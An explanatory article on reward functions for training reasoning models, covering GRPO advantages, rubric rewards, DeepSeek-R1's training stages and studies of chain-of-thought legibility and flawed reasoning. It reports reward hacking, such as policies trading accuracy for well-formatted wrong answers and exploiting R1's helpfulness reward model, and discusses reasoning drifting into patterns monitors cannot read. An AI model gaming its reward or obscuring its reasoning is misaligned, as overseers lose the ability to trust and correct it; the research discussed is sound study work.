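# Reward functions for AI reasoning: scoring correctness, efficiency and coherence, and why good reasoning and correct answers come apart

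## What a reward for reasoning measures

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a reward function scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) as the first models trained successfully this way. The rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

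The simplest reward checks only the final answer, which works remarkably well in mathematics and programming. But people who use a reasoning model usually also want concise reasoning that they can trust and follow. Designers therefore add further rewards, and each addition raises the question of what the combined score measures.

### From a question to an update

A simple example problem is to find the final price of an $80 jacket after a shop takes 25% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. The first discount brings the price to $60 and the second brings it to $54.

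During training, the model answers this question several times. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over all the texts it might write. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from that distribution, including both the reasoning and the answer. Because sampling is random, one rollout may end at $54 and another at $52. The reward function scores each rollout, and the algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. Lambert summarizes the cycle as sampling many answers, stepping towards the correct ones and repeating, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems.

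This loop gives the model no solution to copy, so training can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a toy task that rewarded the model only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the quotation in about 3.5% of attempts at the start. It made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

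### What gets scored, and what does the scoring

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. For example, it might be 1 for $54 and 0 for anything else. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many different programs can solve the same coding task, so the verifier (the program or model that judges whether something passes) typically runs the code against a set of tests rather than comparing it with a single reference answer. For mathematics, a short script extracts the final number, in Lambert's words, "regardless of how the model arrived at it".

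A process reward scores the reasoning, either step by step or as a whole. It might give credit for the line "25% of 80 is 20" even in a rollout that reaches the wrong price. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are reliable and hard to exploit as long as the verifier is trustworthy, but they are sparse and don't show which steps helped. Process rewards are denser, but they usually come from a trained model, which may be biased or badly calibrated. Clay and colleagues found that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced before training, which a sparse reward fails to do. But their tasks were simple enough for an accurate dense reward to be available.

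Designers also have to choose what produces the score. It can be a fixed rule or a learned reward model, which people train on examples of human judgement. After training on many pairs of solutions with the preferred one marked, a reward model might give a tidy solution to the jacket problem 0.9 and a messy one 0.6. Such models can score work that has no answer key, such as an essay or a medical explanation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the scores remain proxies for what the designer wants. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that preference-based models in particular tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

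Their own proposal is to score responses by rubric, a weighted list of written criteria that a model judge marks one at a time. In the explicit version the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" rubric criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. A rubric for the jacket problem could list "the final price is $54" as essential, "the second discount applies to the reduced price" as important and "the solution takes no more than three sentences" as optional. A short response that reaches $54 but takes the second discount off the wrong amount would score (1.0 + 0.3) ÷ 2.0 = 0.65. An answer check is a rubric with only one criterion.

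Rubrics also have weaknesses. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the usual methods combine all the marks into one reward for the entire response, so its good and bad steps receive the same signal. The title of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) indicates that rubrics do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without improving what the designers meant to measure, or while making it worse.

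### How four scores become an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If every rollout for a question earned 1, the policy has nothing to learn from the question; if only one did, that rollout is worth a lot of attention. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which expresses how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Yang and colleagues describe it as widely used for reasoning models. For rollout i in a group of G,

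Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) ÷ s,

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four rollouts for the jacket problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so each reward is 0.5 away from it, and the four squared distances add up to 1. Dividing by G − 1 = 3 gives 0.333, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.577. The two correct rollouts get an advantage of 0.5 ÷ 0.577, or about +0.87, and the two wrong ones get about −0.87.

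Dividing by G − 1 gives the sample standard deviation, which all the worked figures below use. Some implementations divide by G instead. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) does so with groups of four, and the same scores would then give advantages of ±1. The choice scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it never changes the order of the rollouts within the group. With the 64 rollouts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the difference is under 1%.

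With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, the formula gives the lone success +1.5 and each failure −0.5, so a rare success influences training more than a common one. When all four scores are equal, every distance from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. Some developers leave out the division by s because it may bias training according to how difficult each question is. Without it, the group 1, 1, 0, 0 would produce ±0.5. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which accompanies a popular training library, explains how to switch the division off.

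The algorithm then raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. It limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a mistake in the second line of a solution that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process-reward version, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from that point on.

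### Several criteria, one number

GRPO needs a single reward per rollout. A designer who cares about correctness, brevity and clarity has three, and the common practice is to add them up with weights:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Each r is the score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. Adding the weighted scores together loses information. Under equal weights, for example, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format earn the same total, as Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Normalising the totals within a group can erase further distinctions, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO*.

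### Four gaps between good and correct

Here, an answer is correct if it matches the reference or passes the automatic check. Reasoning is sound if each step follows from what precedes it and the steps support the answer. Reasoning is good if it has the qualities its users want overall, including a correct answer, soundness, usefulness, brevity and readability. Four invented solutions to the jacket problem show how a solution can meet some of these standards but not others.

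The first solution reads: "25% of 80 is 18, which leaves 62. 10% of 80 is 8, and 62 − 8 = 54." The answer is correct, but the reasoning is unsound. A quarter of 80 is 20, and the second discount should be calculated on the reduced price, but the two errors happen to cancel. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark on which up to 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems had invalid reasoning behind them, though the models tested are now old. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains why a user might care even when the answer is right. People also use the written steps for debugging and teaching, and software agents act on them, so one wrong step can cause harm later.

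A solution could open with "25 + 10 = 35", never use the 35, and go on to compute 60 and then 54 correctly. The opening line is true but contributes nothing. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity (the step contains no error) from utility (the step helps to reach the correct answer). They also distinguish both from coherence, which requires that earlier steps supply whatever a step relies on. "10% of 60 is 6" is valid arithmetic about the jacket, but it is incoherent if nothing has yet explained where the 60 came from. The difference between validity and utility matters for process rewards because a designer can score a step either by whether it is right or by how likely the solution is to succeed from there. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) reports evidence that these signals may be largely independent. In the jacket problem, "25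 + 10 = 35" would be scored as right, but it could score badly on likelihood of success, since a policy that has just written 35 may go on to take 35% off.

A third solution is correct and sound throughout, but tedious to read. It finds 1% of 80, multiplies up to 25%, converts everything to cents, starts again in fractions and checks the result twice, all in one paragraph. It can be hard to tell how much of this work is wasted. Lambert notes that heavy reinforcement learning often makes responses longer, and that the extra length correlates strongly with better results. The second check might catch a mistake on a hard problem, but on this one it just adds computing time and makes the solution more tedious to read.

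The last solution reads, "The discounts total 35%. 35% of $80 is $28. The jacket now costs $52." It is brief and orderly, but its answer is wrong. An answer check catches the error, but a reward that responds mainly to presentation may well miss it.

Suppose these four solutions form one GRPO group. The table compares an answer check with an equally weighted sum of three marks, each 0 or 1, for correctness, brevity and clarity. The long solution fails on brevity and clarity, and the other three pass on both.

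| Solution | Price | Sound? | Answer check | Advantage | Sum of three marks | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that cancel | $54 | No | 1 | +0.50 | 3 | +0.78 |
| Idle first step | $54 | Yes | 1 | +0.50 | 3 | +0.78 |
| Long and hard to read | $54 | Yes | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | −1.31 |
| Polished but wrong | $52 | No | 0 | −1.50 | 2 | −0.26 |

The answer check rewards all three correct solutions equally, including the one with cancelling errors. Adding marks for brevity and clarity penalises the rambling solution so heavily that it scores below the one with the wrong price. A weight of 3 on correctness would fix that order, giving the rambling solution 3 points and the wrong one 2. No weights on these three marks can separate the solution with the cancelling errors from the one with the idle step, because their marks are identical. Separating them requires a reward based on the reasoning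 itself, such as the rubric criterion about the reduced price, and a judge that applies it accurately.

Polished wrong answers also occur in real training. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with a reward that weighted accuracy, format and length equally. Over five steps of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model shifted to short, well-formatted, incorrect responses. After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three benchmarks had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under the same weights, so the outcome also depends on the model's initial ability.

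## DeepSeek-R1: rewards for accuracy, readability and helpfulness in one system

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published R1's training method in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. The company let outside scientists examine the models for the journal, which is rare in the industry, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Others have since built stronger open models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 open models on three benchmarks, where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 81% and R1 averaged 70%. R1 is still worth studying because DeepSeek published its rewards, the order in which it applied them, and two experiments on the effects of individual rewards.

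### R1-Zero: accuracy plus format

The team first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual step in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain that human examples might have confined the model to human ways of solving problems. Their reward had two parts with equal weight:

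R = accuracy + format.

The accuracy part was an ordinary automatic check of mathematics answers and code. The format part checked only that the model had put its reasoning between two tags, separate from the answer, and no part of the reward scored the content of that reasoning.

Giving format the same weight as accuracy may be less risky than it looks from the runs of Yuan and colleagues, in which a model traded accuracy for format and brevity. A format reward stops affecting the advantages once every rollout earns it, because a score that all the rollouts share cancels out. Suppose that four rollouts all use the tags correctly and two of them reach the right answer. Their totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and their advantages are ±0.87, the same as for totals of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A length score can keep varying between rollouts, and so keep affecting their advantages, long after they all use the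 correct format.

Guo and colleagues used no learned reward models for reasoning, whether for answers or for steps, because they had seen policies hack such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up also takes computing power and complicates the process. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, which gave it more than five million chances to find a flaw in the scoring.

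On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as the model discovering reflection by itself. But they also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which they say caused a jump in both accuracy and length, so the longer limit may explain part of the change in style.

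The reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. The team suspects the mixing came from the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not favor staying in one language.

### A reward for staying in one language

For R1 itself, the team added a third score:

language consistency = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

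If someone asks the jacket question in English and the model writes 40 words of reasoning, 34 of them English, the score is 0.85. The team added this score directly to the rest of the reward. Because it can't exceed 1, a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one when both follow the format. The correct solution in this example earns 1 + 1 + 0.85 = 2.85, while a wrong one entirely in English earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

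The language reward can still have a large effect when all the answers in a group are correct. With an accuracy reward alone, such a group contributes nothing to training. But if its four language scores are 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98, the standard deviation is only 0.0115, and dividing by it gives advantages of ±0.87 again. A difference of two words in a hundred then affects the policy as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer in another group.

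The formula measures only one part of readability. Fluent English nonsense would score a perfect 1, and a clear Chinese explanation that borrows an English technical term would lose points.

The team tested the effect of the language reward with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and compares the results. The supplement to the *Nature* article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the test. The team used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that also mixes languages during reinforcement learning, and trained it for about 5,000 steps with the reward and about as long without it. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The chart's scale for consistency runs only from about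 0.86 to 1.00, so most words seem to have stayed in the target language even without the reward.

The team accepted the small loss in coding performance because people prefer readable output. They measured that loss in a single comparison on a 7B model, so it could be different at R1's full size. The reward also did not eliminate language mixing. Guo and colleagues report that R1 may reason and respond in English when someone asks a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

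### Four stages

R1's training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

1. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. They call the result Dev1.
2. They applied reinforcement learning with the rewards for accuracy, format and language consistency, which produced Dev2.
3. They sampled solutions, kept the best, added material such as writing tasks and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. This gave Dev3.
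4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, with rules for reasoning questions, learned reward models for general questions and the language reward for both. The result was R1.

The table gives some of the scores that Guo and colleagues report at different stages of training. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which uses the same scale as ratings for human competitors in programming contests.

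| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (preferred responses) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

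Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, which the team attributes to the small number of readable examples. Later stages recovered the AIME points, but R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, or on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The stages changed the data and the rewards together, so we can't tell from the table whether making the output more readable caused those gaps. The ablation is better evidence on that point, and it showed a much smaller drop in performance.

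### When the helpfulness reward went up and coding went down

No rule can check whether a poem or a piece of advice is good, so the last stage needed learned rewards. The team trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses to questions that did not call for reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. During R1's training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought.

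Even with these precautions, the policy learned to score well without improving. In the *Nature* supplement, the team charts a run of roughly 700 steps in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The chart's axes run from about 3 to 5 for the reward and from about 0.28 to 0.36 for the share of problems solved on the first attempt. The team attributes the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy exploited biases or errors in the reward model and its complex reasoning suffered. The reward model's training pairs also contained no reasoning questions, so it had little opportunity to learn what makes a program correct.

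The team responded by limiting the model's exposure to preference-based rewards, using them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (first posted in 2024 and since updated) argues that such rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 during this round, so using preference-based rewards briefly, alongside rule-based ones, did not visibly harm coding. This did not fix the reward model, though, and Guo and colleagues list reward hacking among the unsolved problems of their approach.

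Some of the gain on ArenaHard, from 75.6 to 92.3, may reflect a better fit to the benchmark's style of judging. An AI judge scores ArenaHard by comparing pairs of responses, and the team used ArenaHard's prompt format when DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs.

### Does an answer-only reward make reasoning unreadable?

Before R1 came out, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that training of this kind puts readable reasoning at risk. He starts with older models such as GPT-4. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 treats its own text much as it treats human writing, because it wasn't trained to write clever prompts for itself. If that text improves the answer, it probably does so through its meaning.

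Training like o1's, by contrast, rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. The pattern may be better reasoning in the ordinary sense, or it may be what Demski calls "subtle styles of self-prompting", wordings that help the model for reasons a reader couldn't detect. If solutions to the jacket problem that contain some odd phrase reach $54 slightly more often, GRPO will make the phrase more common. Demski thinks a model could, in principle, develop a new internal language this way.

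One commenter doubted that training would pull a model so far from ordinary language, because a model that backtracks relies heavily on its pretrained sense of what should come next, which makes its understanding of language hard to discard. The commenter granted that mathematical proof might eventually supply enough training data for a large divergence, but expected a language invented for mathematics to stay intelligible because automatic checking would constrain it. Another participant was less reassured and cited Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which is written in recognisably mathematical English but is still very hard to understand.

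Another reply proposed process supervision, in which a second model checks whether each step is correct, relevant and understandable to people. The objection was that this removes only text that looks strange. Language models probably respond to some patterns that people can't see, as image classifiers do, and those patterns could survive in normal-looking sentences. R1's language reward is especially open to this objection because it only counts words. A participant suggested rewarding reasoning that still works after another model paraphrases it, which would disrupt hidden patterns if the paraphraser varies the wording enough.

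People who oversee AI systems rely on readable reasoning to notice misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training could take this away.

### What measurements have found

Language mixing is the clearest evidence for Demski's mechanism. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 competition mathematics problems in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, switched language on 14.8% of them, and its instruction-tuned version on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with verifiable rewards, switched on 77.4%. The researchers also found that mixing increased during a separate training run. Within the GRPO groups, mixed-language responses did better than monolingual ones, so the algorithm reinforced them.

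Much of this mixing is clearly useful, and a bilingual reader can follow it. In one example, the model uses the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word is a single token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on harder tasks, though their final answers mostly stay in the user's language.

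When Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from using anything but Chinese, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, so the model was also switching languages when it didn't help. DeepSeek's ablation found no comparable loss in mathematics, but the two studies used different models and methods. Li and colleagues imposed the restriction on a finished model, while DeepSeek's model had thousands of training steps to adapt to its language reward. Training a model to reason in one language may therefore reduce accuracy less than imposing the restriction afterwards.

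Li and colleagues found that R1 switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems and R1-Zero on only 10.9%. This doesn't fit DeepSeek's account, because R1 is the model with the language reward. They suggest that the reason may be their sampling method, which always took the most probable next token.

Demski's more worrying possibility is text that nobody can follow. A 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, seemed to find this in R1. An AI grader gave R1's reasoning on difficult science questions an average illegibility score of 4.30, and 29.4% of the samples scored above 7. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected a faulty installation of the model and repeated the experiment through a different hosting company. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that the average was then about 2.3 and no sample scored above 5. R1 also answered more questions correctly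 on the new host, especially those where its earlier reasoning had been gibberish. Jozdien, who wrote the 2025 paper, agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results, but added that illegible text might still help a model somewhat, even if legible text would help it more.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also found R1's reasoning easy to read. An AI grader scored each model's reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it (legibility) and whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer (coverage). R1 received 99.2% of the maximum score for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. The grader flagged occasional switches into Chinese and a few cases where most of the required calculations were missing. The four other models tested, from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for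 legibility.

These scores are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning quickly destroys readability, but they are a weak test of an answer-only reward. R1 had learned from readable examples and had a language reward, and Emmons and colleagues did not test R1-Zero. They also graded only chains that led to correct answers. A high score means that a person could follow the text, though the reasoning may still be confused. The grader also did not look for hidden patterns.

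OpenAI's o3 is a more worrying case. In a discussion of the post *the unintelligibility is ours*, a commenter quotes it writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats a word, and thinks that o3's style drifted because nothing encouraged it to write like a person. Nostalgebraist describes similar text from o3 on difficult science questions. These are anecdotes, but designers need to know what causes the strange wording. A modest readability reward could prevent it with little downside if it is mere drift, but would reduce accuracy if the wording helps the model to think.

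Roytburg and colleagues measured the readability of a model's reasoning by how much it helped weaker models. They took about 84,000 chains of thought from their 12 models and showed progressively longer portions of each to two small, weaker models, which then tried to finish the problem. The score was the weaker models' average success rate over all the portions. R1 came third, although its reasoning was the second longest of the 12. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, wrote much more concisely and came eleventh.

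Across all the models, accuracy and usefulness to the weaker reader had a mildly negative correlation of −0.39, and controlling for length barely changed it. One clear exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which ranked first for usefulness and was about as accurate as R1. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the correlation can't show that rewarding correct answers caused the problem. An off-the-shelf reward model wouldn't necessarily fix it either, because Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of open-source reward models did not track how much a chain helped the weaker models.

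## Right answers from wrong reasoning: experiments in mathematics

None of R1's rewards for reasoning depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Mathematics is a good field for measuring how often correct answers come from flawed reasoning, because people can usually agree on whether a derivation is valid. Researchers who have measured this disagree about whether rewarding answers alone makes it more or less common.

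### Miracle steps

A miracle step is a jump to a correct result that nothing earlier in the solution justifies. The term comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), by a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and several other institutions. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 9,000 problems with a reward that scored only the final answer, and then read the model's solutions.

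One problem asks for two functions, f and g. After two failed attempts, the model writes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 in its fourth step. This answer is correct but doesn't follow from the earlier attempts. The model checks the case n = 1 and concludes that the formulas hold for every n. It then computes f²(n), which here means applying f twice, as n² instead of n. This error doesn't change the answer, so a check of the answer alone gives the solution full marks.

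The team collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to a correct answer. Four people with substantial training in mathematics then judged the solutions and revised the list, which ended up with six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
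| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

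The jacket solution with two cancelling errors would belong in the last row. The most common flaw is one of the mildest, since many teachers would take off only one mark for failing to rule out x = 0. A count of "flawed" solutions therefore includes both small gaps in rigour and results that the model seems to have produced without any basis.

The team suspected that miracle steps come from memory. To test this, they had the model answer without reasoning and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers. It was in 83% of the miracle-step cases, compared with 63% of the other flawed solutions. This suggests memorization, but answers that are easy to guess would produce the same pattern.

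Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The team picked 32 problems that the small model had solved only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 cases, and that of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, in 12 of 25. Problems selected this way are unusually prone to lucky answers, so these rates are a poor guide to the rates on ordinary problems.

### Replacing the answer check with a rubric

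*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* compares two pass rates. Standard Pass@N is the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts reaches the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires sound reasoning in that attempt. Gemini judged the reasoning because there were too many attempts for people to read. On 859 solutions that people had also judged, Gemini accepted 9 of the 304 flawed ones and rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones, so the verified rates are probably somewhat too low.

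On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model trained on answers had a verified rate of 26.7%, 31.2 points below its standard rate. This means that for nearly a third of the problems, it found the right answer at least once but never gave an argument that Gemini accepted.

The team then trained a second model on the same problems with a process reward. They instructed Gemini to write a ten-point rubric for each problem that named specific actions, accepted any valid method and penalised jumps between steps. Another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learned to mark solutions against these rubrics by imitating Gemini's marks. The reward was this copy's mark divided by ten, which replaced the answer check. Such a rubric might give 0.3 to the jacket solution with cancelling errors and 0.9 to the one with the unnecessary first step. These two solutions could not be distinguished by their marks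 for correctness, brevity and clarity.

The verified rate rose to 62.6%, and the gap between the two rates shrank to 21.3 points. Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The team attributes this increase to longer solutions with more checking, which leave more room for minor slips.

The policy could still exploit the rubric reward, because 17.6% of the solutions that received full marks from the rubric model had flawed reasoning. The rubrics gave the rubric-trained model access to the knowledge of Gemini, a far stronger system, which the answer-only model lacked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that knowledge rather than from scoring the reasoning. Gemini also judged the results, but favouritism is a less likely explanation, because it wrongly rejected similar shares of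 both models' sound solutions, about 17% for the rubric-trained model and 16% for the other.

### The case for rewarding answers alone

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers already favours sound reasoning. They were responding to evidence that RLVR only helps a model reach solutions it could already find in fewer attempts. Given enough attempts at each problem, a base model often solves as many problems as its RLVR-trained version, or more. Wen and colleagues suspected that when the base model succeeded only after many attempts, it had often guessed the answer.

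Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It is the same idea as Verified Pass@N. If a model makes G attempts at a problem and d of them succeed in this stricter sense, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − d, K) ÷ C(G, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that K attempts picked at random include no success. Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula but counts every correct answer. Suppose that two of four attempts reach the right answer and only one of those two is sound. There are six ways to pick two attempts. One pair misses both correct answers, so Pass@2 is 5/6, or 0.83. Three pairs miss the sound attempt, so CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5.

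Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version other researchers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems with an answer reward. The base model caught up under ordinary Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could already solve with sound reasoning in a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

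An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, evaluating each chain several times. The researchers checked by hand some of the problems where it had rejected the reasoning behind every correct answer. This check can find chains that the judge wrongly rejected but not those it wrongly accepted, and the trained model's lead depends on both. Programming results offer some independent support, because guessed code rarely passes a set of tests. On most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, a 7B model trained with verifiable rewards had a higher ordinary Pass@K than the model it was trained from.

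### Why a lucky answer can still teach sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound rollout reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β, that the group of rollouts is large and that their rewards are not all equal. The mean reward is

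m = pα + (1 − p)β,

and the expected advantages are

- sound rollouts: (α − m) ÷ s = (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ s
- unsound rollouts: (β − m) ÷ s = −p(α − β) ÷ s.

Here s is the standard deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is the square root of m(1 − m). Since α is greater than β, sound rollouts have a positive expected advantage and unsound rollouts have a negative one. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward does not measure it.

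Suppose that 40% of rollouts are sound, and that sound rollouts succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. The mean reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the standard deviation s is 0.498. The expected advantage is (0.9 − 0.54) ÷ 0.498, or about +0.72, for sound rollouts and about −0.48 for unsound ones.

These are averages, and every rollout with the right answer gets the same advantage, about +0.92, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Of 100 rollouts in this example, 36 are sound and correct and 18 are unsound and correct, so a third of the rollouts that training reinforces have flawed reasoning. Training favors sound reasoning only because unsound reasoning leads to wrong answers more often. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report a similar pattern in their own training run. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly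 almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct responses still had flawed reasoning.

The assumption that α exceeds β looks safe for sound reasoning as Wen and colleagues define it, because reasoning that is both accurate and complete can hardly end in a wrong answer. It is less safe for the ways of working that training strengthens, because a careful way of working can often fail. Suppose a model faces a hard question with four options. If it tries to derive the answer, it usually runs out of space and picks the right option only 20% of the time. If it rules out two implausible options and guesses between the others, it succeeds 50% of the time. When 40% of rollouts attempt the derivation, the mean reward is 0.38 and the standard deviation s is 0.485. The derivation then has an expected advantage of −0.37 and the guess has +0.25, so training discourages the derivation.

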